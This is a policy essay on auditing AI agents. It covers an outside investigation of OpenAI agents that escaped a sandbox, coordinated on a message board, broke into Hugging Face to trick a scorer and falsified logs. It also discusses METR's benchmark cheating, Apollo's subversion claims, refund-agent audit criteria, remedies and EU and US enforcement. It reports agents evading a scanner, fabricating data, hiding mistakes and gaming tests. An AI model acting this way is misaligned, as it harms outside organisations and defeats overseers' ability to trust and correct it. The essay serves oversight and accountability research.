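The board was also not an independent record. OpenAI ran the system that stored it, and agents had administrator access to that system by 19 July, the day before OpenAI made the copy. The investigators saw agents try to delete or edit messages. They never saw an attempt succeed, but they couldn't rule out that some had.

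The transcripts also lacked times for individual actions, which matter when the order of events is in dispute. They gave only approximate start and end times. The investigators estimated the missing times from moments when an agent happened to see the time, for instance after asking its computer for the date. When they tested this method by hiding known times and predicting them, half of the predictions were within about 12 seconds and 99.8% were within five minutes, but the worst was off by nine hours. Logging the time of every tool call would have made these estimates unnecessary.

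### Shutting the model down and keeping the evidence

The investigators could not query the model behind 95% of the agents. By 23 July OpenAI had shut down all work using that family of models and blocked access to the weights. The company found and shut down a leftover version on 29 July, the day the investigators arrived. OpenAI told them that its own researchers couldn't use the model either.

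There were strong reasons to do this quickly. Agents running on the model had escaped their test environment and broken into another company. On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model found keys and code left behind from the earlier break-in and used them to regain administrator access to OpenAI's package store. Leaving all this in place for an investigator to examine would have been irresponsible.

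But containment also left the investigators without access to the model, so they had to infer causes from what the agents wrote. With access, they could have replayed the moments before agents joined the attack, giving them a solvable task or a plainer instruction to see what made the difference. The evidence that impossible tasks mattered is good but indirect. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of its 898 ExploitGym tasks, and that these tasks, 22% of the total, made up 93% of those discussed on the board. An experiment could have tested whether agents with solvable tasks would still have joined the attack once they found the board.

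OpenAI encrypted the model rather than deleting it, so these experiments should still be possible. A mandate could let a company stop a model at once but forbid it to destroy the weights. It could also entitle the reviewer to supervised replays on a sealed machine with imitation targets. The company might still refuse if it thought no machine was secure enough, which would be a serious objection if the model had just defeated one sandbox. The retailer's choice is much easier because it can take away the agent's power to pay refunds and keep the model running for the auditors.

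Cleaning up other systems creates the same conflict. On 6 July, after agents had taken over the package store, OpenAI replaced it with a fresh one. OpenAI told the investigators that this had erased every message on the earlier board, but its report says it preserved the old installation's storage. Both statements can be true if the messages disappeared from the live system but survive in the stored copy. A later investigator should look there for records from the weeks before 7 July.

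### When AI agents read the evidence

Most of the 1,300 transcripts were extremely long, and many ran to millions of tokens (pieces of text roughly the size of a short word). The three investigators couldn't read them in six days, so they gave most of the work to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. The investigators read many messages and selected passages themselves, but often had to accept the agents' account of what had happened without checking it.

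Some of that analysis was wrong. One agent overlooked a large amount of data when it prepared an early chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. The investigators caught these errors only after some time and expect that others remain.

A subtler problem was that the analysis agents sympathized with the agents they were investigating. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code and gave it a harmless-sounding description. The analysis agent that wrote up the case did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second analysis agent, asked to review the case, suggested that the first might have overstated the problem because the other agents on the board had approved the change.

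GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack. Cotra told Axios (*AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*) that the investigators don't believe it deceived them but have no way to confirm this. The arrangement would score close to 0 on the scale that Ghanem and Al-Bander propose for shared technology. The investigators are surely right to reply that a similar investigation in the time available would have been completely infeasible without AI, but that doesn't mean one company's model had to do all the reading. An open-weight model from another developer could have classified a sample of the same transcripts on OpenAI's own machines, so none of them would have had to leave the company. The investigators could then have read for themselves the transcripts on which the two models disagreed.

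The risk is greatest for findings that something didn't happen. The searches found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that did. If the model doing the searching tended to overlook bad behaviour, it would distort findings such as how rarely agents tried to deceive people more than it would distort the count of agents that used the board, which rests on a plain text search.

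### What the outsiders added to OpenAI's account

OpenAI published its own technical report on the same day, 26 August. OpenAI had seen the investigators' drafts and drew on their work. The investigators hadn't seen OpenAI's report, and checking it was outside their scope.

The most useful thing Wijk and colleagues added was the agents' motive. They found that the agents could already generate the answers and mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked so that they could trick it, whereas OpenAI describes the attack as an attempt to find or steal solutions to the test. The difference affects the remedy. A company that accepted OpenAI's explanation might remove the answers from the internet and expect the problem to stop, but agents that wanted to trick the scorer would still have had a reason to break in.

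The outsiders also explained how the attack spread. More than 90% of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began joined in. OpenAI's report contains much less about what the agents told one another, or why they went along with something they recognised as out of bounds. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, points out that OpenAI's report also omits the prompt its researchers gave the agents. The outsiders supply part of this missing information. They report that the instructions told agents to use only the specified vulnerability and warned that any other approach would fail.

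The two accounts are hard to reconcile on one point. OpenAI writes that no tampering it observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors see, but the outsiders found false entries in transcripts that OpenAI had given them. OpenAI may be referring to different logs. Investigators with a mandate to examine its safeguards could have asked which logs it meant.

OpenAI's report gives much more detail about the company's own conduct, some of it unflattering. In late May, an internal team saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym test in which agents were doing both, and the on-call responders advised that there was no need to stop it. In early July, OpenAI found that agents had taken over the package store. It made repairs and restarted its cyber tests on 7 July. The leaders responsible for incident response didn't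 grasp the significance of the message board at the time.

These facts matter more for preventing the next incident than almost anything on the board, but the outsiders had no authority to investigate them. Readers know them only because OpenAI chose to publish them, and can't tell whether the list is complete. OpenAI also claims that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. No outsider has tested that claim, and it is easier to catch an incident that has already been studied than a new one.

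### Was the inquiry independent?

Critics argue that an inquiry on these terms shouldn't be called independent. OpenAI chose the dates, agreed to the questions and could strike out anything non-public, and METR needs OpenAI's goodwill to be invited back. On this view, OpenAI got the credit for an outside investigation without submitting to one. Some critics think the investigators should have withdrawn when they saw how much lay outside their remit.

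Wijk and colleagues call the exercise "an excellent precedent". They credit OpenAI with bringing them in during its own investigation and sharing more than a thousand unredacted transcripts. They also admit they worried that if the report made OpenAI regret inviting them, other companies might keep outsiders away after the next serious incident. They say this worry influenced judgment calls in drafting, editing and redaction, though they stand by their conclusions.

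The critics are right about the terms, but they go too far in saying the report wasn't independent in any sense. The investigators corrected a widely repeated account of the motive, published the list of what they weren't allowed to examine, and got better data by saying plainly that theirs was inadequate. If they had withdrawn after the first visit, nobody outside OpenAI would have seen the other thousand transcripts. Their findings about the agents deserve a good deal of trust, subject to the doubts about AI analysis. The report isn't evidence either way on whether OpenAI acted responsibly, so OpenAI shouldn't get credit for passing a test of that.

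The worry about deterrence is reasonable, since OpenAI had no duty to let anyone in. But it forces investigators to weigh the accuracy of a sentence against its effect on companies that aren't involved, and readers can't tell which sentences were softened. The pressure comes from companies' freedom to refuse the next inquiry, so more careful investigators wouldn't solve the problem. An agreement signed before any incident, with fixed terms for access and redaction, would remove much of that pressure.

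## Fixing the evaluation criteria before the review

In June 2026 METR tried to measure the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. This is the length of task, in human working time, at which METR predicts a model will succeed half the time. The model cheated so often that the result depended on how METR counted the cheating.

| How METR counts cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
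|---|---|---|
| As failure (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all (METR discards those attempts) | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Too long for METR's tasks to measure reliably |

METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task disallows. In one task, for example, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. Discarding such attempts left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks, so discarding them is not a neutral choice.

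Someone who chose the rule after seeing these results could make the model look either modest or extraordinary. METR already had a standard rule, so it was hard to accuse it of picking the number it liked. Fixing a rule in advance determines which result counts, but it can't make up for weak evidence. METR also published the other two results and said that none of the three was a robust measurement.

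The retailer's auditors face the same problem with refunds. Without written criteria, they can call any number of bad refunds a failure, and the head of customer operations can call the same number acceptable.

### Writing a criterion

A criterion for an agent needs four parts. The retailer's could look like this.

| Part | Wording | Argument it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Authorised scope | The agent may refund up to $200 in total on an order. Above that, a manager must approve the order and amount before payment. | Whether two refunds of $175 break the limit, or whether approval the next morning is good enough |
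| Evidence | The payment processor's and approval server's records for March | Whether the agent's own account is enough |
| Threshold | Either no violations, or violations in under 1% of refunds | How many violations are too many |
| Verdicts | Supported, contradicted or undecidable, with a rule for each | What to conclude if records are missing |

The scope should describe the outcome the company wants to prevent, not one method of causing it, because agents find methods that nobody thought of. It should also name the agent's version and settings. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) warns that adding a tool or relaxing a filter can change a system's risks even if the model stays the same. It calls for audit findings to lapse automatically when their assumptions no longer hold.

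A verdict of "undecidable" is useful because it keeps reviewers from accepting a company's assurance in place of missing evidence. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) describes a case where this matters. OpenAI said its own outside testers had confirmed that GPT-5.5's final safeguards blocked every verified high-severity cyber jailbreak (a prompt that gets around the safeguards). The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) could not properly test that final version. OpenAI may well be right, but the claim is undecidable on AISI's evidence.

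A company shouldn't benefit from causing a gap in the evidence. When it refuses access without adequate justification, Brundage and colleagues say auditors should draw an adverse inference, as financial auditors do. It seems fairer to treat the refusal as a separate failure, as with a lost log, because it doesn't show that the agent did anything wrong.

The auditors should give the audit committee a dated copy of the criteria before they see any results. The company needs to know the criteria but not the test cases, because the support team could prepare the agent for those cases alone. If the review reveals something unexpected, the auditors can add a criterion, provided they label it as late and still report the verdicts under the original criteria.

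### Six violations in 1,200 refunds

Suppose the auditors draw 1,200 of March's 31,000 refunds at random and find that six break the limit. The measured rate is 6 / 1,200 = 0.5%. Another sample might have contained three violations or ten, so the auditors also need an interval. A sample this size would contain six or more violations only 2.5% of the time if the true rate were about 0.2%, and six or fewer only 2.5% of the time if it were about 1.1%. The 95% interval therefore runs from roughly 0.2% to 1.1%, or about 60 to 340 violations in March.

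If the criterion was "never", the first confirmed violation contradicts it and the interval is irrelevant. But finding no violations in a sample of 1,200 could not have supported "never" either, because up to about 0.25% of the month's refunds, or nearly 80, could still be bad. The auditors would have to check every refund.

If the criterion was "under 1%", the verdict depends on what the auditors wrote down about uncertainty.

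| Criterion | Verdict |
|---|---|
| No refund breaks the limit | Contradicted |
| Under 1% of the sampled refunds break it | Supported |
| Under 1% of all refunds break it, and the whole 95% interval must be below 1% | Undecidable |
| Under 1% of all refunds break it, and the auditors must be 95% confident that the rate is below 1% | Supported, narrowly |

The last two rows differ because the interval allows for error in both directions, while the final row allows only for the true rate being higher than the observed one. This makes the upper limit about 0.98% instead of 1.1%. Both methods are reasonable, so the auditors should choose one before they count anything.

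The definition of a violation matters just as much. Suppose a manager approved two of the six refunds the next morning. If late approval counts, only four violations remain, the interval's upper end falls to about 0.85%, and the data support even the stricter "under 1%" criterion. The choice of denominator can also change the result. If only 60 of the sampled refunds exceeded $200 and all six violations were among them, the agent broke the limit in 10% of the cases where it applied.

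The auditors could resolve the undecidable verdict with a larger sample. Twelve violations in 2,400 refunds would give the same 0.5% rate, but the upper end of the confidence interval would be about 0.9%. They should set the rule for extending the sample in advance, because auditors who keep sampling until they get the answer they want will get it too often.

"Never" is the better threshold here, since a simple block on payments could enforce it. A percentage makes more sense for judgment calls, such as whether a customer's photo shows a broken coffee machine, but it makes no sense for rare, serious failures. Anthropic's six break-ins in 141,006 test runs, a rate of about 0.004%, would easily pass an "under 1%" criterion.

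### Checking that a test supports the claim

Reviewers can measure what an agent did by counting refunds, but to test what it could do, they also need criteria for whether a test is valid. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (May 2026) asks evaluators to state the claim they are testing and choose a setup that fits it.

To estimate the most a model can do, evaluators should use the strongest credible harness and a realistic token budget. When AISI raised the budget in one set of cyber tests from 10 million to 100 million tokens, performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising at the higher limit. A low score on the smaller budget would therefore have been weak evidence of the model's limits. To compare models, evaluators should keep the tasks, scoring and budget the same. To test a safeguard, they should use the strongest attack the relevant kind of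 attacker could mount.

The guidance also lists five problems that can distort a result: a model may exploit a shortcut in the scoring, refuse the task, already know the answers, face a task that cannot be solved, or deliberately do badly. METR first estimated the time horizon of the earlier GPT-5.4 at about 13 hours. The estimate fell to about 6 hours after human reviewers found that some of the successes came from shortcuts. A report should state how many results each problem affected and how the evaluators scored them.

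This advice is sensible, but OpenAI states in a footnote that it doesn't try to settle how outsiders should evaluate misalignment, or what a model tends to do rather than what it can do. For a misbehaving agent, that question matters most. A stronger harness might produce misbehaviour that customers would never encounter. The reviewer of a deployed agent should probably start with the instructions, tools and settings in live use, then test with a stronger harness and report those results separately.

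### How testable are Apollo's four claims?

Apollo Research's assessment at OpenAI is a current example of this difficulty. The table lists the four claims as thezvi quotes them, with the evidence that could settle each.

| Claim | What would contradict it | What it would take to support it |
|---|---|---|
| "Training did not incentivize subversion" | Training attempts in which subversion earned a higher reward | Rewards and transcripts from all the training in scope |
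| "Strong evaluations and red teaming do not elicit subversion" | One valid test that produces subversion | Many well-resourced tests that the model doesn't recognise as tests |
| "Models have not attempted subversion during internal use" | One genuine attempt | Complete transcripts and a reliable way of finding attempts |
| "Reasoning behind subversion would be detectable" | Known cases that the monitors miss | A high catch rate, and reason to think unknown cases are similar |

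Every verdict depends on what counts as "subversion". UA.News describes Apollo's subject as attempts by models to undermine their alignment mechanisms or weaken controls on future versions. A workable criterion would list acts, such as disabling a monitor or giving false information to a reviewer. Requiring evidence of a secret agenda as well would be a mistake, because a transcript may show the act clearly without revealing any agenda. The definition of scheming in OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) does include that requirement.

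Apollo can test the training claim for whatever training it can see, but "incentivize" needs a threshold, because a training run can include a huge number of attempts and a few may earn a reward for bad behaviour by accident. According to IT-Online's *OpenAI discloses new agent issues, sets up reporting framework* (2026), during training many instances of GPT-5.6 Sol wrote themselves instructions to hide mistakes from the user. If the assessment covers that model, Apollo could compare the rewards for attempts with and without these instructions. The result would be relevant to the claim only if hiding mistakes from a user counts as subversion.

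The claim about evaluations is the easiest to contradict. But CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* points out that staged tests are easy to misread, because researchers deliberately introduce threats of shutdown or chances to evade oversight. The criterion should specify which of these provocations are fair. Support for the claim depends on how much effort went into testing it, so the criterion should also state how much testing "strong" support requires. Reviewers should also check whether the model noticed it was being tested. In an earlier test of GPT-5.5 that OpenAI cites, Apollo found moderate or stronger signs of such awareness in 52% of the samples designed to tempt the model to underperform.

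Apollo Research could also weaken this claim by making it comparative. In July 2026, its *Scheming research* reported no evidence that GPT-5.6 Sol posed a substantially higher risk of catastrophic scheming than the baseline models. This is a valid finding about whether the risk is increasing, but it could be true even if all the models were dangerous.

The claim about internal use may already be false if taken literally. During internal use, the OpenAI model split its authentication token to get past a scanner, which is an attempt to subvert a safeguard on most definitions. The claim could still be true for the specific models and periods that Apollo and OpenAI have agreed on, so the published verdict needs to name them.

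"Would be detectable" is the hardest claim to test because it covers cases nobody has found. Apollo could mix known examples of subversion into ordinary transcripts and count how many the monitors catch. Catching all of 60 randomly chosen examples would support a catch rate of at least about 95% for examples of that kind. That result wouldn't apply to models that had learned to leave their intentions out of their reasoning. METR is somewhat reassured that OpenAI caught GPT-5.6 Sol's fairly open misbehaviour, but says it could become more worried if future models appeared much better behaved. Apollo should test this claim before it relies on having found no attempts during internal use, because a poor detector would also find none.

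### A severity scale with room for near misses

A verdict that the agent broke a rule doesn't show how much the violation matters. The scale below rates this on five factors, each scored from 0 to 2.

| Factor | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual harm | None | A small loss or exposure | A serious loss, injury or break-in |
| Reach | Only the operator | One outside person or organisation | Several, or the public |
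| Reversibility | The operator can undo everything | The operator can undo part of it, or all of it at real cost | Permanent |
| Concealment | The agent reported the act or left it in plain view | The agent omitted it from its account | The agent took steps to hide it |
| Recurrence | Once | Repeatedly, in one version or setting | Across versions, or after a repair |

Reviewers should report all five scores and send any case that scores 2 on any criterion to someone above the team that runs the agent. Adding the scores up would hide important differences between cases. An agent that deliberately concealed a harmless error would get a total of 2, the same as one that openly caused a small loss to one customer, though the concealment may be a stronger sign of future problems.

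In one of six cases that OpenAI disclosed in September, a model was answering a routine question about earnings in a California county. It found an exposed API key (a credential for using someone's software service) and used it without authorisation. When it still couldn't get the figures, it made them up and presented them as data from the requested source. Based on the published facts, the case probably scores 1 for reach and 2 for concealment. Recurrence is harder to score from outside, since OpenAI said the six reports shouldn't be taken as evidence of how often models misbehave.

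A near miss scores 0 for harm, and usually for reach and reversibility. It still belongs on the scale because the same behavior may cause harm next time. In the weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI staff twice saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet. Both warnings would have scored 0 on a scale that counted only actual harm.

Reviewers can include near misses by scoring harm, reach and reversibility a second time, based on what would probably have happened if the agent had taken one more step with the access it already had. Without that limit, they could imagine a catastrophe behind every error. They should also record what prevented the harm. If the retailer's payment block stops a $350 refund, the safeguard worked as intended, but if the payment fails only because the customer's card has expired, the harm was avoided by luck.

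CNA's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain* relays a Reuters report that OpenAI's agents hijacked a dormant German wiki in the spring and that OpenAI knew but did not disclose it. OpenAI later said the activity wasn't a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported. That resemblance is a reason to disclose the activity, because a problem is usually worse when it recurs after the company knows about it.

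OpenAI has since published criteria for such cases in *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, but some of the same thinking remains. IT-Online reports that OpenAI will prioritise new mechanisms, meaningful changes in known behaviour and findings that challenge assumptions about safety. These priorities suit a research journal, but they would give low priority to the hundredth identical bad refund. Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* explains that investigators ask what happened, what remains unknown and whether anyone outside was affected. They then place the case in one of three tracks based on how much more investigation it needs, which helps with scheduling but doesn't measure severity.

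### What each assurance level lets an auditor claim

Two auditors can reach the same verdict with very different grounds for confidence. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show this difference. Unlike Charnock and colleagues' proposed access levels, AALs describe how far readers can rely on an auditor's conclusion.

| Level | What it requires | What the auditor can claim | What could still escape |
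|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months, query access to several versions of the model, some internal information | These tests found no evidence of the problem in this system | Any deliberate concealment, and gaps between documents and practice |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months, grey-box access, internal records, interviews across several teams | The company's own tests are reproducible and it followed its release rules in the areas examined | Problems outside the sample, hidden systems, sophisticated fraud |
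| AAL-3, high | Several years, white-box access, continuous monitoring, authority to examine anything | No undisclosed training run above an agreed size took place | Deception that compromises the monitoring or involves several parties |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous checks on hardware and software, several independent teams, unannounced inspections | The company complied even if it was trying to cheat | Entirely new methods of evasion |

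In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered only AAL-1 immediately achievable. They expected AAL-2 to be feasible by mid-2026 and thought that, with heavy investment, AAL-3 might be feasible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027. They roughly estimated that an audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 at AAL-1, $1 million or more at AAL-2, and several million a year at AAL-3 or AAL-4. They recommended AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies.

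A high assurance level means an auditor can be very sure of the result, even if the result is that a company's safeguards are terrible. The level also limits which criteria make sense. METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol used query access and OpenAI's answers to a questionnaire, which is roughly AAL-1. METR warns against treating the evaluation as formal oversight, because OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that depended on non-public information.

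Apollo's four months, with internal records and approved interviews, look closer to AAL-2. That should be enough to catch careless safety work and any cherry-picking of results by OpenAI. It isn't enough to support the claim that "models have not attempted subversion during internal use" across the whole company, which would need something like AAL-3. The retailer doesn't need a framework this elaborate, but its auditors should still say whether they checked the payments themselves or accepted the support team's figures.

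### Who should set the criteria

The company that runs an agent knows the agent best and can write criteria fastest, but it also has the most to lose from strict criteria. According to ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*, OpenAI's framework lets any employee flag a case and ask for disclosure, but technical staff decide whether to disclose it. If a reviewer had been applying a written rule on unauthorised activity, OpenAI could not have settled the wiki case by deciding what counted as a security incident.

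Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be able to define the metrics and criteria instead of validating whatever approach the company has chosen. A reviewer has less reason than the company to set an easy test, but may be tempted to set one that is sure to find something. If each reviewer writes their own criteria, their results also can't be compared. A standards body could fix this by defining terms and severity scores for the whole industry. The Indian Express article *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* quotes OpenAI as saying that no industry-wide framework yet sets explicit standards for disclosing misalignment. OpenAI plans to develop more objective criteria with other developers, outside researchers, standards bodies and regulators. This plan is welcome, but a body dominated by developers might adopt its members' existing practices.

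Only the law can make a criterion compulsory for an unwilling company, but legislators are badly placed to choose sample sizes for refund agents. The law can set the minimum criteria and specify which incidents companies must report, a standards body can define the terms, and the reviewer can write the thresholds and tests for a particular agent. Brundage and colleagues would add a nonprofit to oversee the auditors. Its standards would need government approval, and it could withdraw an auditor's accreditation.

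The company should be able to comment on the criteria before the review starts, because it may spot a rule that makes no sense for its system, but it shouldn't have a veto. At the retailer, management sets the $200 limit as a matter of business policy, the auditors write the criterion that tests it, and the audit committee approves the wording. If the head of customer operations thinks next-morning approvals should count, the time to argue for that is before the review starts.

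## Choosing a remedy and making it binding

The retailer's auditors have found six refunds that broke the $200 limit, but the agent will keep paying refunds the same way until somebody changes it. The auditors must choose a change that would stop the violations, and find out who can make it and who can require it.

### Remedies from mild to severe

The times in this table are rough estimates for a well-organised company.

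| Remedy | What it stops | What it costs | How fast it works | Who carries it out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warn users | Reliance on the agent's mistakes, if people read the warning | Some trust | Hours | Deploying company |
| Require human approval | Actions that a person would refuse | Staff time and slower service | Hours to days | Deploying company |
| Lower limits | Large losses from a single action | More cases for staff | Minutes to hours | Deploying company or tool provider |
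| Remove tools or credentials | Everything the agent did with them | The functions that needed them | Minutes | Whoever controls the account |
| Revert to an earlier version | Faults that came with the newer version | Recent improvements, including security fixes | Hours, if the old version still exists | Deploying company or model developer |
| Retrain the model | A tendency in the model itself | Computing power, new tests and perhaps new faults | Weeks to months | Model developer |
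| Suspend the agent | All its new actions | The whole service for a time | Minutes to hours | Deploying company, or the developer by cutting off the model |
| Withdraw the agent or model | All future use that the supplier controls | The product, and every customer's service | Days to months | Whoever supplies it |
| Notify and compensate | Further harm to people who can now protect themselves | Payments and legal exposure | Days for a notice, months for payment | Usually the deploying company |

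A more severe remedy isn't always better. Suppose 5% of the agent's refunds exceed $200. On a day with 1,000 refunds, managers have to approve about 50, which takes an hour and 40 minutes at two minutes each. If the auditors demanded approval for every refund, approvals would take staff more than 33 hours a day. Suspending the agent would take even more staff time, because staff would also have to deal with the customers. Blocking any payment that takes an order's total refunds above $200 without prior approval would have stopped all six violations, so the more severe remedies would not have prevented any more.

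Approval also works less well as the number of requests grows. A manager who sees 50 a day may read them, but one who sees 1,000 will probably start approving them without reading. Approval is better kept for the few actions where a mistake is expensive. A warning is even less effective, because an agent can pay a bad refund without anyone reading or relying on its answer.

Removing a credential is usually the fastest way to stop an agent, provided the agent has no copy of it or substitute for it. OpenAI's agents regained administrator access on 19 July with keys and code left over from an earlier break-in. The company should therefore cancel every credential the agent could have reached, and issue new ones only where it still needs them.

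Reverting to an earlier version helps only if that version behaves better. The auditors can test this by replaying the bad conversations on it before customers use it again. Retraining may eventually fix the cause, but it is slow and can teach a model to hide a behaviour instead of dropping it. A company that plans to retrain therefore still needs a limit or a block to protect people in the meantime. A developer can withdraw a model by switching it off on its own servers, but it can't recall weights that other people have already downloaded.

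None of these steps repairs past harm. People may need to be notified before they can protect themselves. For example, neither of the two organisations that Anthropic had reached by July had noticed Claude's break-ins. When an agent issues refunds over its limit, the retailer mostly loses its own money. But if the agent sends a customer's $350 refund to the wrong card, the customer is still owed the money, and the retailer should pay it at once and recover the loss later.

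### Which company has to act

The retailer runs the agent, another company developed the model, and a payment processor supplies the tool that moves the money. Each can make changes that the others can't.

The retailer can change the agent's instructions, permissions and approval rules on the same day, but it can't change what the model learned in training. The developer can retrain the model or withdraw it for everyone, but it may never see the orders and approvals that show a refund was wrong. The processor can refuse payments above a cap, whatever a customer has told the agent, but it may not know which payments were approved. It also has no duty to the retailer's auditors unless a contract creates one.

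The EU AI Act divides its duties among model providers, system providers and deployers. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that agents increase the differences in what these companies know. A finding that "the company" must fix the agent could therefore leave each waiting for the others to act. The finding should name the part that failed, the company that controls it and the people responsible for the change.

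If the fault is in the model, the retailer can limit its effects but can't fix it, and the developer's other customers may have the same problem. The auditors should be free to send the finding to the developer, and the retailer's contract with the developer should require a reply.

### How strong the reviewer's power should be

Reviewers can have four strengths of power over a company that would rather not act.

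The weakest remedial power is the power to publish. It relies on other people to respond, such as customers who leave or legislators who ask questions. OpenAI's assessors have roughly this power, since ITPro mentions plans for public reports but no power to order a repair. Brundage and colleagues propose ways to give audits financial consequences, including audit requirements in government purchasing and clearer insurance cover for AI risks. Publication is much less useful to a mid-sized retailer's auditors, since few people would read a report about its refund agent.

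Under a duty to comply or explain, the company must carry out a recommendation or give reasons for refusing by a set date. This makes the finding harder to ignore and lets the reviewer challenge a bad reason, but the company can still give one and do nothing.

A reviewer with a power of referral can pass the case to a regulator, prosecutor or court. This power is only as strong as the body that receives the case. The reviewer also needs permission to hand over confidential evidence, so a broad non-disclosure agreement could make the power useless.

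An order requires the company to act, with a penalty if it doesn't. It is the only one of these powers meant to work on a company that has considered the finding and still disagrees.

There is a good case for letting one body investigate and another give orders, as long as the second has to answer quickly. Engineers may say less to a reviewer who can shut down their project, and a reviewer who is good at spotting problems may be a poor judge of the harm a shutdown would cause. The exception is an emergency, when the reviewer should be able to give orders because they may be the only person who understands the danger in time.

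### The EU's powers over general-purpose models

Until August 2026, the European Commission depended on companies to volunteer access to their models. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI* reports that OpenAI offered the Commission access to GPT-5.5 Cyber in May, while "four to five meetings" with Anthropic about its Mythos model had not led to access. Since 2 August, the Commission's AI Office has been able to use legal powers against providers of general-purpose models, and these powers work in four stages.

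1. Request information (Article 91). The Commission can demand the documents a provider must keep, along with anything else it needs to assess compliance. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that each request must state its legal basis, purpose and deadline, and warn of fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers.
2. Evaluate the model (Article 92). If the information isn't enough, or if the Commission needs to investigate a systemic risk, the AI Office can test the model itself or appoint independent experts. It can demand access through an interface or by other technical means, including source code.
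3. Require measures (Article 93). The Commission can ask the provider to comply with its duties, reduce a serious risk that an evaluation has substantiated, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. If the provider of a model with systemic risk offers commitments, the Commission can make them binding.
4. Impose a fine (Article 101). The maximum is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, that is €600 million.

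A request under Article 93 is close to an order in practice, because a provider that ignores it risks a fine. A provider also risks a fine for refusing access under Article 92. Embedded assessors lack this power to compel access, but the Commission could lend it to them by appointing them as its experts. A provider can respond to the Commission's preliminary findings before the Commission imposes a fine, and the EU's Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

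So far the Commission appears to have used only the first stage. The AI Office sent its first requests in late August (24 August according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, 29 August according to Mondaq). Some concerned safety, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. Others went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data.

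ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions in early November about their agents' escapes from test environments, while it was still analysing the answers about safety. It asked how many incidents there had been, which models were involved and which incidents had happened in Europe. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said that the companies had reported incidents but that the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press.

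In October, *AI must remain under human direction* (Constantin, 2026) relayed a Euronews report that the AI Office was "investigating" both companies. Virkkunen described the process more modestly in November, saying that information requests come first and that investigations are also possible. Later that month, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that civil society groups were urging EU leaders to back full enforcement.

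The powers were three months old, so it is too early to call them a failure. But Virkkunen also said that companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing. More requests for information won't solve this, because a company can't hand over information it doesn't have. The Commission would need the second stage, in which experts can examine the models and ask for the underlying logs.

Constantin also reports that lawyers dispute whether the Act covers these incidents. One likely difficulty is that the Act applies mainly to models that a company places on the EU market, whereas about 95% of the agents that OpenAI's outside investigators studied ran on an internal research model. Interpreting "use" under the Act to include internal use would help the Commission, but OpenAI could challenge that interpretation in court.

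### National authorities and high-risk systems

The AI Office also oversees AI within the largest online platforms and search engines, but national market surveillance authorities enforce the rules for most high-risk systems.

Besides their existing inspection powers under product safety law, these authorities can demand a high-risk system's source code, but only after showing that they need it to assess compliance and that tests and documents have not been enough. If a company doesn't carry out an order to correct, withdraw or recall a system in time, the authority can restrict or ban the system and must tell the other EU countries. It can also require changes to a high-risk system that complies with the rules but is still dangerous. Fines for breaking the main duties can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

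Most of this can't happen until the duties on high-risk systems start, in December 2027 or August 2028 depending on the system. Even then, the refund agent probably isn't high-risk, so the retailer's auditors can't count on a national authority to enforce their findings.

### What the proposed US federal law would require

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would give outside reviewers of AI developers a legal right of access. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in July, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists it as pending in committee. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that OpenAI supports the bill's audit provisions.

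The bill covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and creates two kinds of review for the larger ones.

| | Compliance audit | Independent verification |
|---|---|---|
| Which developers | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years |
| Question | Did the developer follow its own safety framework? | Are the framework, monitoring and safeguards good enough? |
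| Frequency | Every year | Ongoing, with a report at least every six months |
| Access | All records, staff and systems reasonably necessary for the audit | The same, with unredacted material on request |
| Duty to fix | The developer must follow its own framework, so a serious deviation may itself be a violation | The developer must reply to recommendations, but the bill sets no penalty for refusing a change |
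| Who can compel | The US Attorney General and participating state attorneys general | The same officials, for access and replies |

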